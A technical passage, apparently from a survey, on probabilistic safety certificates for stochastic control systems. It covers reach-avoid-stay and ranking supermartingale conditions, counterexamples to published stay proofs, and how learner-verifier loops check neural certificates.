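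In one example, a robot moves towards its goal in small steps, and its certificate remains valid as long as it slips backwards on at most a quarter of them. If the monitor always bets its full stake, each slip multiplies its wealth by 1.75 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.75. On a slope where the robot slips half the time, it typically takes about 34 steps for the monitor's wealth to reach 100. But the monitor cannot rule out a one-in-a-million jump that has not yet happened, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the system will stay in the region forever.

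### Staying with bounded disturbances

If the disturbances are bounded, the target may contain an absorbing core, a set where the system stays forever with probability 1 once it enters. For example, in the system x' = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.5, the interval from −1 to 1 is absorbing, because from any state in it, the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 away from 0.

With a disturbance limit of 0.51, the system eventually leaves the region with probability 1, but leaving requires a long run of disturbances that are almost all close to the limit in the same direction. Starting from 0, the system stays for a million steps with probability above 99.9%, so the eventual exit hardly matters in practice. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) similarly criticizes infinite-horizon guarantees under bounded disturbances for not distinguishing between levels of risk, and uses finite-time probabilities instead.

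### Staying for a fixed time

A finite horizon allows the certificate to increase slightly on average. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, use a bound that goes back to Kushner. It requires a nonnegative function V that is at least 1 wherever the system has left the region, and that satisfies

GV ≤ −αV + β

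inside the region, for some α ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0. The probability of leaving by time T, starting from x, is then at most

- V(x) + βT, if α = 0
- 1 − (1 − V(x))·e^(−βT), if α > 0 and β ≤ α

The bound for α = 0 follows from the maximal inequality. V rises by at most β per unit of time on average, so V plus β times the remaining time is a nonnegative supermartingale. It starts at V(x) + βT and reaches at least 1 if the system leaves the region.

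For the constant-noise system, V = x² gives GV = −2x² + 0.1, so α = 2 and β = 0.1. Starting from 0, the probability of leaving by time T is at most 1 − e^(−0.1T). This bound is loose, since the system stays for 6,500 time units on average. The steeper function V = e^(8(x² − 1)) gives a much tighter bound. Its GV never exceeds 0.000365, so α = 0 and β = 0.000365, and V(0) is about 0.000335.

The mean exit time u gives a third certificate, V(x) = 1 − u(x)/u(0). V is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edges, and applying the generator to it gives exactly 1/6,546. The table compares the three bounds on the probability that a system starting from 0 leaves the region.

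| Time T | x² | e^(8(x² − 1)) | 1 − u(x)/u(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 0.40% | 0.15% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% | 15% |

If the specification requires the system to stay with probability 0.99, these functions certify that it will do so for 0.1, 26 and 65 time units respectively. The last figure is close to the true limit, but an engineer can rarely calculate the mean exit time for a system with several state variables and a neural controller.

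These bounds extend to an infinite horizon only if β = 0, because otherwise βT grows without limit. Likewise, the guarantees from the reach-avoid polynomials of Mazouz and colleagues extend to an infinite horizon only if the certificate has no allowance per step.

### Barrier functions and finite abstractions

For finite horizons in discrete time, the main alternative to a barrier function is a finite abstraction, which divides the region into cells and treats each cell as a single state. Laurenti and Lahijanian show that both methods approximate the same backward recursion. This recursion also gives the exact reach-avoid probability, but here it computes the probability of failure. When no steps are left, that probability is 1 outside the safe region and 0 inside. Computing the recursion exactly requires an integral at each of infinitely many states.

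A barrier function B replaces the final 0-or-1 function with one that is at least as large everywhere. The method then finds β, the largest average increase of B in one step from anywhere in the safe region, and assumes this increase at every step. If B is at most η on the initial set, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least 1 − (η + βH). A finite abstraction instead does the backward calculation using the worst case within each cell. In the version Laurenti and Lahijanian analyse, each probability of moving from one cell to another is known only to lie in an interval, and a small linear programme finds the worst combination of these probabilities.

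One comparison of the methods uses a random walk that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 at each step. The walk starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The true probability of success from the worst starting state is about 0.99.

| Method | Certified probability |
|---|---|
| Barrier: the 0-or-1 function itself | 0 |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 4 | 0.83 |
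| Abstraction with 20 cells | 0.76 |
| Abstraction with 100 cells | 0.975 |

The 0-or-1 function fails because a walk at the edge leaves with probability of about one half, and the bound applies this risk at all ten steps, even for a walk near the centre. Other barriers have the same problem to a lesser degree, so their bounds do not generally converge to the true probability, whereas bounds from abstractions converge as the cells shrink.

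Abstractions need a lot of computing time to reach this accuracy. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the method solves a linear programme for each cell at each step. A barrier function requires only one optimisation, though often a hard one, and may not need a grid for linear or polynomial systems. But barriers also scale badly, because the number of terms in a polynomial grows quickly with the dimension, and checking a neural barrier can take exponential time. Laurenti and Lahijanian conclude that the choice should depend on the application.

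### Time in the region, returns and mean time to failure

A system that cannot stay in the target forever may still spend nearly all its time there. In the long run, the state of the constant-noise system has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.05. The edges of the target interval are about 4.5 standard deviations from the centre, so the system spends about 8 millionths of its time outside. For a camera drone that needs to keep its subject in view, this fraction may be more useful than the probability of never leaving.

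The constant-noise system also returns to the interval infinitely often with probability 1, so it satisfies □◇R with probability 1 and ◇□R with probability 0. A proof can use Orey's theorem, which Abate and Ichtchenko take as their starting point. By this theorem, if the probability of later visiting a set B is at least some fixed positive number from every state in a set A, then almost every run that visits A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often. Here A is the whole line and B is the interval. The theorem does not limit how far the system strays between visits, so a specification with a hazard needs a separate guarantee that the system avoids it.

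Research on walking robots often uses the mean time to failure. *Stochastic stability analysis of legged locomotion using unscented transformation* (2022) describes walking as metastable, which means a robot can walk for a long time but is certain to fall eventually. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) applies this idea to neural walking policies. It approximates the closed loop with a finite set of states and estimates the average time before a fall from the eigenvalues of the transition matrix.

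### Proving that a system stays forever

To prove a positive probability of staying forever, a certificate must not increase on average anywhere in the sublevel set, including its lowest part. Tkachev and Abate use Kushner's local form of the maximal inequality, which also bounds the risk for a barrier function. Suppose a nonnegative V satisfies E[V(x')] ≤ V(x) at every state where V(x) < δ, and all these states lie in the target. Then a system that starts at x stays in the target forever with probability at least 1 − V(x)/δ.

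Requiring that V not increase on average, even where it is lowest, rules out persistent noise. Suppose V has a minimum. From a state where V takes this value, the next value cannot be lower, and its average must not be higher. The next value must therefore equal the minimum with probability 1, so the states where V is lowest form an absorbing set.

For the constant-noise system, V = x² meets the condition only where |x| is at least 0.224. Closer to 0, the noise raises V faster than the drift lowers it. A proof that exempted this inner interval could still show that each time the system leaves the interval, it has at most a 5% chance of reaching ±1 before returning. But the system leaves the interval again and again, and it eventually leaves the target with probability 1. Any certificate for staying should be checked for this problem, including the RAS certificate of Neustroev and colleagues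 and the discrete-time certificates known as stabilising ranking supermartingales.

Tkachev and Abate call a continuous V locally excessive if it meets Kushner's condition, its sublevel set lies in the region, and V is zero exactly on the region's largest absorbing set. Such functions can exist even when the noise is strong. For example, let x' = 1.5·x·ξ, where ξ is standard normal. The mean of x² grows by a factor of 2.25 per step, so x² does not qualify. But |x|^0.4 does, because its mean shrinks by about 1% per step. From x = 0.01, the system therefore stays between −1 and 1 forever with probability at least 0.84. With a factor above about 1.89 instead of 1.5, the typical size of x grows, so the stay probability is zero from every state except 0 and no locally excessive function exists.

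These functions also help calculate the stay probability far from the absorbing set. Tkachev and Abate considered a nonlinear system on a square of half-width 0.6, with noise proportional to the distance from the centre. The squared distance is locally excessive with δ = 0.25, so a system within about 0.07 of the centre stays in the square forever with probability at least 0.98. The stay probability from any other state is therefore within 0.02 of the probability of reaching a small square around the centre before leaving the large one. They approximated that second probability with 50 steps on a grid. The calculation took 24 hours, and its total error could be as large as 0.232.

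Proofs of permanent safety can go wrong in continuous time as well. A 2021 paper, *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, stated that a system stays safe forever with probability 1 if a function h, positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, satisfies Gh ≥ −h, where Gh is the expected rate of change of h. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes this with Brownian motion on the positive half-line. If h(x) = x, then Gh = 0 and the condition holds, but Brownian motion eventually becomes negative with probability 1. The faulty proof divides time at the moments when the path crosses a certain level, and assumes that the resulting intervals cover the whole future. But a Brownian path that reaches the level crosses it infinitely often within an instant. Five later papers had relied on the theorem.

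So and colleagues also show how strong a push is needed to keep a system inside a region when the noise remains active at the edge. Let h be the distance to the edge, and let the noise have unit strength. If the drift pushes the system away from the edge with strength 1/√h, the system can still get out, even though the push grows without limit near the edge. A push of γ/h is enough if γ is at least ½. No real motor can supply either push at arbitrarily small distances.

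## Certificates that cover reaching, avoiding and staying together

Neustroev and colleagues extend the idea behind the RASM to all three requirements. Their reach-avoid-stay (RAS) certificate is a single function V that takes low values deep inside the target and high values on the unsafe set. Their theorem gives a correct bound for reaching and avoiding, but its bound for staying is wrong for some systems. This is because none of the conditions stops V from rising on average near its minimum. An earlier certificate for discrete-time systems has the same flaw. Adding one condition fixes both certificates, but that condition rules out persistent noise and is harder for a computer to check.

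### Four levels and six conditions

The RAS certificate uses four positive levels, α_S < β_S < α_RA < β_RA. The states where V is at most α_S form the inner set. If V depends only on the state, the conditions are:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. V(x) ≤ α_RA on the initial set.
3. V(x) ≥ β_RA on the unsafe set.
4. Outside the target, GV(x) ≤ −ζ for some ζ > 0, wherever V(x) ≤ β_RA.
5. There are states with V(x) ≤ β_S, and they all lie in the target.
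6. Inside the target, GV(x) ≤ −ξ for some ξ > 0, wherever V(x) is between α_S and β_RA.

In the general version, V, ζ and ξ can also depend on time, provided that ζ and ξ each have an infinite integral over all future time.

According to the theorem, a policy with such a certificate satisfies the specification with

ε = 1 − α_RA/β_RA and δ = 1 − α_S/β_S

where ε is the probability of reaching the target safely and δ is the probability of staying there. Levels of 0.1, 1, 2 and 20, for example, give 0.9 for both.

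Conditions 4 and 6 together make V fall on average wherever it is between α_S and β_RA. They do not restrict GV inside the inner set. The RASM likewise has no such restriction anywhere in the target, but it does not guarantee anything about what happens after the system arrives there.

### The proof and its last step

Let ψ be the first time that V drops below α_S or reaches β_RA. Before ψ, V falls on average at a rate of at least ζ or ξ, so ψ is finite with probability 1. (The published proof uses the larger of the two rates where it needs the smaller, which makes no difference if both are constant.) Stopping V at ψ gives a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at α_RA or less, so it reaches β_RA with probability at most α_RA/β_RA.

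In all other runs, the system reaches the inner set before V reaches β_RA, so it has not touched the hazard. Since the inner set lies in the target, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least ε. This part of the proof is sound, provided the system cannot leave the region where V is defined before V reaches β_RA.

The last step of the proof restarts the system at ψ, when V is at most α_S, and applies the maximal inequality again to conclude that V ever reaches β_S with probability at most α_S/β_S. The system is in the target while V is below β_S. But the inequality requires V to be a supermartingale after ψ, and the paper's lemma shows this only for the process frozen at ψ. The real system keeps moving through the inner set, where V may rise on average. Neustroev and colleagues' separate stay-only certificate relies on the same step.

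The last step also relies on V being at most α_S at time ψ, which is true only for runs that arrived safely. Even a corrected version of this step would therefore support only the conditional reading of δ, which gives a joint probability of ε·δ.

### Three systems that satisfy the six conditions

Let V(x) = x², with the levels 0.1, 1, 2 and 20. The target is the interval from −1 to 1, the initial set contains the states with x² ≤ 2, and the hazard begins at x² = 20, at a distance of about 4.5 from 0. With these choices, only conditions 4 and 6 depend on the dynamics. All three systems in the table satisfy them, because GV is at most −0.1 wherever x² is between 0.1 and 20. The last column gives the true probability of staying in the target forever, starting from x² = 0.1.

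| System | GV | Claimed δ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| dX = −X dt + σ dW, σ² = 0.1 | 0.1 − 2x² | 0.9 | 0 |
| dX = (X − 20X³) dt + X dW | 3x² − 40x⁴ | 0.9 | 0 |
| dX = −X dt + X dW | −x² | 0.9 | 0.968 |

Neustroev and colleagues assume throughout that the drift and the noise both vanish at an equilibrium in the target. The system with constant noise, which eventually leaves the target, violates this assumption. The pendulum in their own experiment violates it too, because constant noise acts on its angular velocity. The pendulum therefore also eventually leaves its target with probability 1.

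The second system shows that this assumption does not close the gap. Its drift and noise both vanish at 0, but near 0 the drift pushes the state away. The logarithm of |X| drifts at rate 0.5 − 20X², which is positive when |X| is below about 0.16, so a path that starts anywhere except 0 never settles there. It spends nearly all its time within 0.5 of 0, but it reaches a distance of 1 after about 5 million time units on average, and goes on doing so from time to time. (The paper also requires a Lipschitz continuous drift. Changing the drift beyond |x| = 5 achieves this without affecting the argument.)

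Without repair, the certificate still bounds the risk of each excursion from the inner set. Suppose V has risen to 0.2. Since V − 0.1 is a nonnegative supermartingale until V falls back to 0.1, the probability that V reaches 1 first is at most 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. For the constant-noise system, the true probability is about 0.05%. An engineer who also knows how fast V can rise on average inside the inner set can use the finite-horizon bounds of Santoyo and colleagues instead.

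### Repairing the stay guarantee

The last step becomes valid if we also require GV ≤ 0 inside the inner set, as in Kushner's condition for staying. Under this condition, a system that arrives safely stays in the target with probability at least 1 − α_S/β_S. Only the third system meets the condition with V = x².

For that system, the repaired certificate proves a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. We can compare this with the exact value, because |X|³ stays constant on average. Starting from x² = 2, the probability of reaching the inner set safely is

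1 − (2^1.5 − 0.1^1.5) / (20^1.5 − 0.1^1.5) ≈ 0.969

and the probability of staying from there is 1 − 0.1^1.5 ≈ 0.968. Their product is about 0.94. Much of the difference comes from the choice of V, as the table shows for a power of the distance from 0 that is closer to 3.

| Event | Certified with power 2 | Certified with power 2.9 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival in the inner set | 0.9 | 0.965 | 0.969 |
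| Staying after safe arrival | 0.9 | 0.965 | 0.968 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.930 | 0.938 |

The repaired conditions give a stronger guarantee than the product. Because V now never rises on average anywhere below β_RA, a single use of the maximal inequality shows that V ever reaches β_RA with probability at most α_RA/β_RA. In all other runs, except a set with probability zero, the system returns to the inner set each time it leaves the target. After each return, it stays in the target forever with probability at least δ, so the probability that it leaves infinitely often is zero. The system therefore avoids the hazard forever and eventually stays in the target with probability at least 1 − α_RA/β_RA. For V = x², this bound is 0.9, while the exact probability is 0.968.

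The product is lower because leaving the target at any time after reaching it counts as a failure. That is right for a drone that has to film from the moment it arrives, but too strict for one that only has to end up over the pad.

Neustroev and colleagues' second experiment uses a two-dimensional system whose noise is proportional to the state. If the control pushes towards the origin, as they describe, the squared distance r² from the origin satisfies G(r²) = −2.96r² everywhere. A valid stay guarantee therefore exists for this system, but the six conditions alone do not provide it.

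### Stabilising ranking supermartingales

The same kind of gap affects the stabilising ranking supermartingale, a discrete-time certificate from *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022). It involves no hazard and is meant to guarantee stabilisation with probability 1 from every starting state. Earlier work on learned stabilising controllers had assumed that the system cannot leave the region once it enters, so reaching the region was enough to guarantee staying there. Ansaripour and colleagues wanted to drop this assumption because small disturbances may well push a balanced pendulum out of its region.

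They assume that the system moves at most a distance Δ in one step. The certificate V has Lipschitz constant L, and for some positive numbers ε, M and r it must satisfy three conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. E[V(x')] ≤ V(x) − ε wherever V(x) ≥ M.
3. V(x) ≥ M + L·Δ + r at every state outside the region.

The states with V ≤ M serve as the inner set. One step from there can raise V to at most M + L·Δ, so the system cannot leave the region in a single step. To leave, it would have to raise V by the remaining r, even though V falls on average.

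The proof has two parts. Condition 2 implies that the system reaches the inner set with probability 1 from anywhere, which is correct. The other part claims that, from the inner set, the system ever leaves the region with probability at most

p = (M + L·Δ) / (M + L·Δ + r)

If so, it leaves and returns more than N times with probability at most pᴺ, which tends to zero, and it must eventually stay.

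In the full proof in the paper's appendix, the argument for p starts when V first exceeds M and freezes V when it falls back to M or below. The maximal inequality then bounds the probability that the system leaves the region before returning to the inner set. The proof covers only this first excursion, although the system can leave the inner set again after returning.

A random walk shows that the conclusion can be false. Let

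x' = x − 0.1·sign(x) + w

with w uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let the region be the interval from −6.2 to 6.2. Take V(x) = |x|, M = 5 and r = 0.1. The largest step is Δ = 1.1 and L is 1, so condition 3 requires V to be at least 6.2 outside the region, and it is. When |x| is at least 5, a step cannot carry the walk past 0, so |x| falls by exactly 0.1 on average. All three conditions hold.

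Yet from anywhere in the region, 13 disturbances in a row that each push outwards by more than 0.6 take the walk out. Every block of 13 steps has the same tiny probability, 0.2¹³, of containing such a run, so the walk eventually leaves with probability 1. The drift then brings it back, and the process repeats. In the long run the walk spends about 2% of its steps outside. It also goes more than 1 beyond the edge infinitely often, so it is not stable even by Ansaripour and colleagues' formal definition, which requires the walk to converge to the region.

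Their second theorem bounds the expected total number of steps outside the region by

V(x₀)/ε + (M + L·Δ)·(Γ + L·Δ) / (r·ε)

where Γ is the largest value of V in the region. For the walk started at 0, this is 4,453 steps. The true number is infinite. The theorem fails because its proof uses p as the probability of ever leaving again.

The paper's introductory example has the same difficulty. It is a one-dimensional system that can reach any state from any other with positive probability. A bounded region therefore cannot contain an absorbing set, so under the continuity assumption of Tkachev and Abate's theorem, the system leaves the region infinitely often.

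The two experimental systems may be different, because their disturbances are small and bounded. The learned policies could well keep the state in some inner part of the region under every possible disturbance, but the certificates do not prove this. The values of p that Ansaripour and colleagues report, 0.78 for a linear system and 0.97 for a pendulum, are upper bounds on the probability of a single excursion.

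### A budget for time outside the target

There is a short proof that the system eventually stays in the region if V also cannot increase on average inside it. Each step outside the region lowers V by at least ε on average, and steps inside do not raise it on average. Since V starts at V(x₀) and cannot become negative, the expected number of steps outside is at most V(x₀)/ε. This is finite, so with probability 1 the system eventually stays inside the region. The certificate provides both V(x₀) and ε, and the bound does not require a limit on step size.

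Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, generalise this argument to every specification in linear temporal logic that must hold with probability 1. They use Streett pairs, which consist of two sets of states P and Q. A run satisfies the pair if it visits P only finitely often or visits Q infinitely often. The certificate is a nonnegative function V such that, on average,

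- V falls by at least ε in the next step from every state that is in P but not in Q
- V rises by at most a fixed amount from states in Q
- V does not rise from any other state.

The proof relies on a convergence theorem of Robbins and Siegmund, which implies that, with probability 1, either the total decrease is finite or the total permitted increase is infinite. In the first case the run visits P outside Q only finitely often, and in the second it visits Q infinitely often.

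For ◇□R, P is everything outside the target and Q is empty, so V must not rise anywhere. For □◇R, which only requires the system to keep returning to the target, P is the whole state space and Q is the target, so V may rise in the target. The stay proofs above go wrong because their certificates let V rise in the inner set. Such a certificate can prove that the system keeps returning to that set, but not that it stays there.

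More complicated specifications need memory of what has happened so far. Abate and colleagues add a finite automaton that tracks the run, and look for one function V for each of its Streett pairs. They also look for an invariant, a set of combined states that contains the start and that the system never leaves. Each V then has to meet its conditions only on the invariant.

One of their examples is a complete reach-stay-avoid problem. The system x' = κx + w starts at x = 100, with w uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. It must not go below −1 before it settles between −1 and 1. With κ = 0.5, the state can never fall below −0.2, because 0.5·(−0.2) − 0.1 = −0.2, so it never reaches the hazard. Until the automaton registers arrival, V is x + 1, and it falls by at least 0.5 per step on average. Afterwards V is 0, and the state cannot leave the interval from −0.2 to 0.9.

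By the budget argument, the system settles in at most 101/0.5 = 202 steps on average. It actually takes exactly seven, because seven halvings reduce 100 to 0.78 and the disturbances add less than 0.2 in total. In examples like this one, a solver can find κ, V and the invariant together.

The method covers only specifications that hold with probability 1. The system dX = −X dt + X dW, observed at regular intervals, would need a different certificate, because it has a 3% chance of reaching the hazard when it starts from x² = 2.

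### Why the repaired condition is hard to check

Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan had earlier proposed a certificate without the gap for programs with random choices. It requires V to fall on average outside the region and not to rise on average inside it. Ansaripour and colleagues rejected this certificate because their verifier could not check it.

The verifier evaluates V only at grid points, so it must establish a strict decrease at every grid point where the condition applies, with a safety margin that covers the states in between. If the condition applies everywhere, this is impossible on a closed and bounded state space, because a continuous V has a minimum there and cannot decrease further at that point. Exempting a small set around the minimum makes verification possible but leaves the gap in the proof.

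The repaired RAS certificate has the same difficulty. In the system dX = −X dt + X dW, GV is 0 at the origin. A program that computes an upper bound on GV over a small cell around the origin will usually get a slightly positive number, however small the cell is. The engineer then has to treat the neighbourhood of the equilibrium separately. A quadratic function may work there, because a smooth system behaves almost linearly close to an equilibrium. Or the engineer can prove that the system never leaves some small core under any disturbance.

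### Lyapunov-barrier conditions

The conditions of Meng and Liu avoid the gap from the start. They name a closed and bounded set A where the system should settle, and require V to be small near A and to fall on average everywhere else. Let d(x) be the distance from x to A. For three functions α₁, α₂ and α₃ that are 0 at 0 and strictly increasing, V must satisfy

α₁(d(x)) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(d(x)) and GV(x) ≤ −α₃(d(x))

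at all states within some distance of A. The second inequality must hold for every perturbation of the drift up to a given size. V is therefore 0 on A and positive elsewhere, and it may not rise on average even on A. A system that satisfies these conditions cannot leave A once it is there.

Now suppose that every state within distance r of A is safe and that the initial set lies within this distance. Then, with probability at least

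1 − (largest V on the initial set) / α₁(r)

the system never touches the hazard and converges to A. It therefore also eventually stays in any slightly larger target. The proof applies the maximal inequality once to bound the probability of ever getting as far as r from A. It then shows that the system converges to A in almost every run that never gets that far.

For dX = −X dt + X dW without perturbations, A is the point 0 and V is again x². If the system starts at x² = 2 and the hazard is at x² = 20, the theorem gives a joint probability of 0.9, as does the repaired RAS certificate.

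The perturbations are a more serious matter, although the paper presents them as the reason for calling the guarantee robust. Suppose a steady push of strength c > 0 acts on the same system:

dX = (c − X) dt + X dW

The push keeps moving the state away from 0, and the noise is active whenever the state is not at 0. The state therefore exceeds every level infinitely often, however small c is. With c = 0.01 it spends only about one millionth of its time above 1, but the probability that it stays below 1 forever is zero. So no V can satisfy Meng and Liu's conditions for this system if the conditions allow perturbations, however small. The conditions can hold with perturbations only if neither the perturbations nor the noise can carry the system out of A.

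Another theorem in the paper adds a barrier function B to raise the probability to 1. As printed, it requires B(x) to lie between 1/α₁(d(x)) and 1/α₂(d(x)) for suitable increasing functions α₁ and α₂. B would then have to be infinite on A, so no finite function can satisfy this. The condition makes more sense if B grows without limit towards the hazard, as in a remark after the theorem. Even then, Meng and Liu warn that such barriers may require impulse-like control actions to cancel the noise, and a motor with limited torque cannot supply them.

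### Declaring when the stay begins

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) handles specifications that hold with probability below 1 by combining two functions, one for safety and one for progress. It also uses a different kind of finite automaton, which checks ◇□R by waiting for the controller to signal that the system will stay in the target from then on. If the system leaves the target after that signal, the run fails permanently.

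This turns the stay requirement into an avoid requirement. It also gets round the problem that the time of the last entry is not a stopping time, because the controller must base its declaration only on what has happened so far. Declaring too early raises the risk of failure, and if the controller never makes the declaration, no run satisfies the automaton. A sensible controller could make the declaration when it reaches an inner set.

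The safety function S starts at or below some negative number −h and is at least 0 once the run has failed. Wherever S is at most 0, it must fall by at least ε on average, and its possible changes in one step must lie in an interval of length m. The probability that S ever reaches 0 is then at most

exp(−8·ε·h / m²)

To see why, let θ = 8ε/m². A standard inequality for bounded random variables shows that exp(θ·S) is a nonnegative supermartingale while S is below 0. It starts at exp(−θh) or less, and the run can fail only if it reaches 1.

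The progress function is nonnegative and falls on average until the automaton reaches an accepting state. For ◇□R, this is a state after the declaration with the system still in the target. In accepting states, the function may rise by a limited amount. With probability 1, the run therefore either visits accepting states infinitely often or reaches S ≥ 0. The progress condition adds nothing to the failure probability, just as the reaching condition adds nothing in a RASM.

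Both functions must satisfy their conditions under the same controller and declarations. Otherwise the two proofs could apply to different policies, as with the delivery robot.

The toy system that multiplies x by 0.5 or 1.2, each with probability one half, shows how the safety function works for staying. Suppose it starts at 0.1, the target runs from −1 to 1, and the controller makes its declaration immediately. With S = ln|x|, the average change per step is ½·ln 0.6 ≈ −0.255, and the possible changes lie in an interval of length ln 2.4 ≈ 0.875. Since h is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the probability that the system ever leaves the target is at most 0.0022. Applying the maximal inequality to |x|³ gives a better bound of 0.001.

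In this example S tends to −∞ as x approaches 0. Something like this is unavoidable if the certificate is to prove a positive probability of success. If S had a lowest value at or below 0, it could not decrease from there by at least ε, as the condition requires. S must therefore be unbounded below, but a continuous function on a closed and bounded state space is always bounded. This rules out an ordinary neural network on such spaces, where most methods for learning certificates work.

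The paper avoids the problem by using linear functions on an unbounded line. Its main example is a random walk with steps between −2 and 1 that gets stuck if it goes beyond 100. It uses S = (5/16)x − 9 to prove that the walk returns to the negative half of the line infinitely often with probability at least 1 − e^(−10), or about 0.99995. None of its test specifications has the form ◇□R.

The exponential in the proof makes it possible to use bounded functions again. In the toy system, θ is about 2.67, so exp(θ·S) is |x|^2.67. This function is continuous, equals 0 at the origin, and never rises on average. An engineer training a neural certificate on a bounded region can look for such a function directly, though it will still be difficult to check near the origin.

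### Staying under every disturbance

If the disturbances are bounded, the engineer can avoid the delicate condition near the minimum of V by finding an absorbing core inside the target. Once the system enters this core, it never leaves. A RASM whose target is the core proves that, with probability p, the system reaches the core without touching the hazard, so p is also the joint guarantee for reaching, avoiding and staying. V may rise freely inside the core, because the proof of staying no longer depends on V.

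The predictive controller of Bahari Kordabad and colleagues similarly combines one certificate that keeps the system away from the unsafe set, one that guarantees progress towards the target, and one that keeps the system in the target.

Outside the target, the controller solves an optimisation problem over a finite number of future steps, applies the first action of the solution, and repeats the process from the new state. The constraints rule out contact with the unsafe set under every possible disturbance. The optimal cost serves as the progress certificate, so no one has to train a separate function. Once the state is inside the target, a local controller keeps it there.

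In the robot example, this method works from a considerably larger set of starting states than an earlier method based on Lyapunov functions. It can also follow a moving target, because the controller solves a new problem at each step. Its guarantee holds only while disturbances stay within the assumed limit. If a gust exceeds it, the local controller may fail to hold the robot in the target, and the proof does not give a probability for that case.

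## Training neural controllers and checking them against the specification

A certificate is a function whose conditions have to hold at infinitely many states. For a simple system, an engineer can sometimes find one by hand, but this rarely works with a neural controller. The usual approach is to train a second neural network as the certificate and have a computer check that it meets the conditions.

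### The learner-verifier loop

Žikelić and colleagues divide the work between a learner, which trains the networks, and a verifier, which tries to prove that the certificate is valid. For a RASM, the procedure has four steps:

1. The learner pre-trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. It then trains the policy and the certificate V together to reduce a loss, which measures how far V violates the conditions at a stored set of states. If V reaches 1.2 at a stored initial state, for instance, the loss includes a penalty of 0.2, because V may be at most 1 there.
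3. The verifier covers the state space with a grid and tries to prove the conditions for all states in every cell.
4. If it succeeds, the procedure stops with a proof. Otherwise the verifier returns the states where a check failed, the learner adds these counterexamples to its stored states, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with a finer grid.

The last layer of V applies ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, so there is no need to check that V is nonnegative. If the procedure runs out of time, it returns "unknown". The learner can also train only V and leave an existing policy unchanged.

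### Why sampled checks are not a proof

A loss of zero shows only that V satisfies the conditions at the stored states. If the conditions fail on one ten-thousandth of the state space, a check of 10,000 random states will miss that region about 37% of the time. Even a region this small can make most runs fail. For example, every successful run has to cross the thin band around the target, so if the policy pushes the system back there, hardly any run will succeed.

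More samples make a large undetected region less likely, but they never rule out a small one. A proof needs some fact about what happens between the sampled points.

### Lipschitz bounds in discrete time

In discrete time, the verifier uses Lipschitz continuity. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy, and suppose every state lies within distance τ of a grid point. At each relevant grid point x, the verifier checks that

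E[V(x')] < V(x) − τ·K, with K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1)

The margin τ·K covers the states in between. Moving a distance τ away from x lowers V by at most L_V·τ and raises E[V(x')] by at most L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. These two bounds add up to τ·K.

For example, let x' = x + u + w with the policy u = −0.2x, a disturbance w uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and V(x) = 2|x|. Then L_f = 1, L_π = 0.2 and L_V = 2, so K = 4.4. At the grid point x = 1, V falls from 2 to 1.6 on average. With τ = 0.05 the margin is 0.22, and the check succeeds because 1.6 is less than 2 − 0.22 = 1.78. This proves that V falls by at least 0.18 on average from every state between 0.95 and 1.05. The true figure is at least 0.38, but the bound is lower because it adds the effects of changes in x and u, which partly cancel.

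At x = 0.5, V falls by only 0.2, which is less than the margin, so the check fails even though V decreases on average from every nearby state. Halving τ to 0.025 reduces the margin to 0.11, and the check succeeds.

The verifier also needs E[V(x')], which has no simple formula when V is a neural network. It splits the range of disturbances into intervals, finds an upper bound on V for each, and averages the bounds, weighted by the probability of each interval. With four equal intervals, the bounds at x = 1 are 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8. Their average is 1.65, which is above the exact expected value of 1.6 but still low enough.

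The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of grid points. In the table, each state variable has a range of width 2, and τ = 0.025.

| State variables | Grid spacing | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 6,400 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 1.7 million |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 655 million |
| 5 | 0.01 | 320 billion |

The spacing shrinks because the distance between two states is the sum of the differences in each variable. Halving K would allow τ to double, which in five dimensions would cut the number of points by a factor of 32. The learner therefore also penalises large Lipschitz constants.

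### Interval bounds in continuous time

In continuous time, the verifier has to bound GV, which involves the first and second derivatives of V. Neustroev and colleagues use interval bound propagation, in which each layer takes an interval for each input instead of a single number and returns intervals that contain every possible output. The same technique works for the derivatives of V because they have exact formulas in terms of the network's weights. The network needs smooth activation functions such as tanh, because the common ReLU function has no second derivative at zero.

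A certificate with a single neuron shows how this works. Let dX = −X dt + 0.5 dW and V(x) = 1 + tanh(x − 3), which gives

GV(x) = −x·V'(x) + 0.125·V''(x)

With t = tanh(x − 3), V' = 1 − t² and V'' = −2t(1 − t²). On the cell from 1 to 2, t lies between −0.964 and −0.762, so V' lies between 0.071 and 0.420. The drift term is therefore at most −1 × 0.071. To bound V'', interval arithmetic multiplies the largest value of −2t by the largest value of 1 − t², although these occur at opposite ends of the cell. This gives an upper bound of 0.810, while the true maximum is 0.640.

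| Cell | Drift term at most | Noise term at most | GV at most |
|---|---|---|---|
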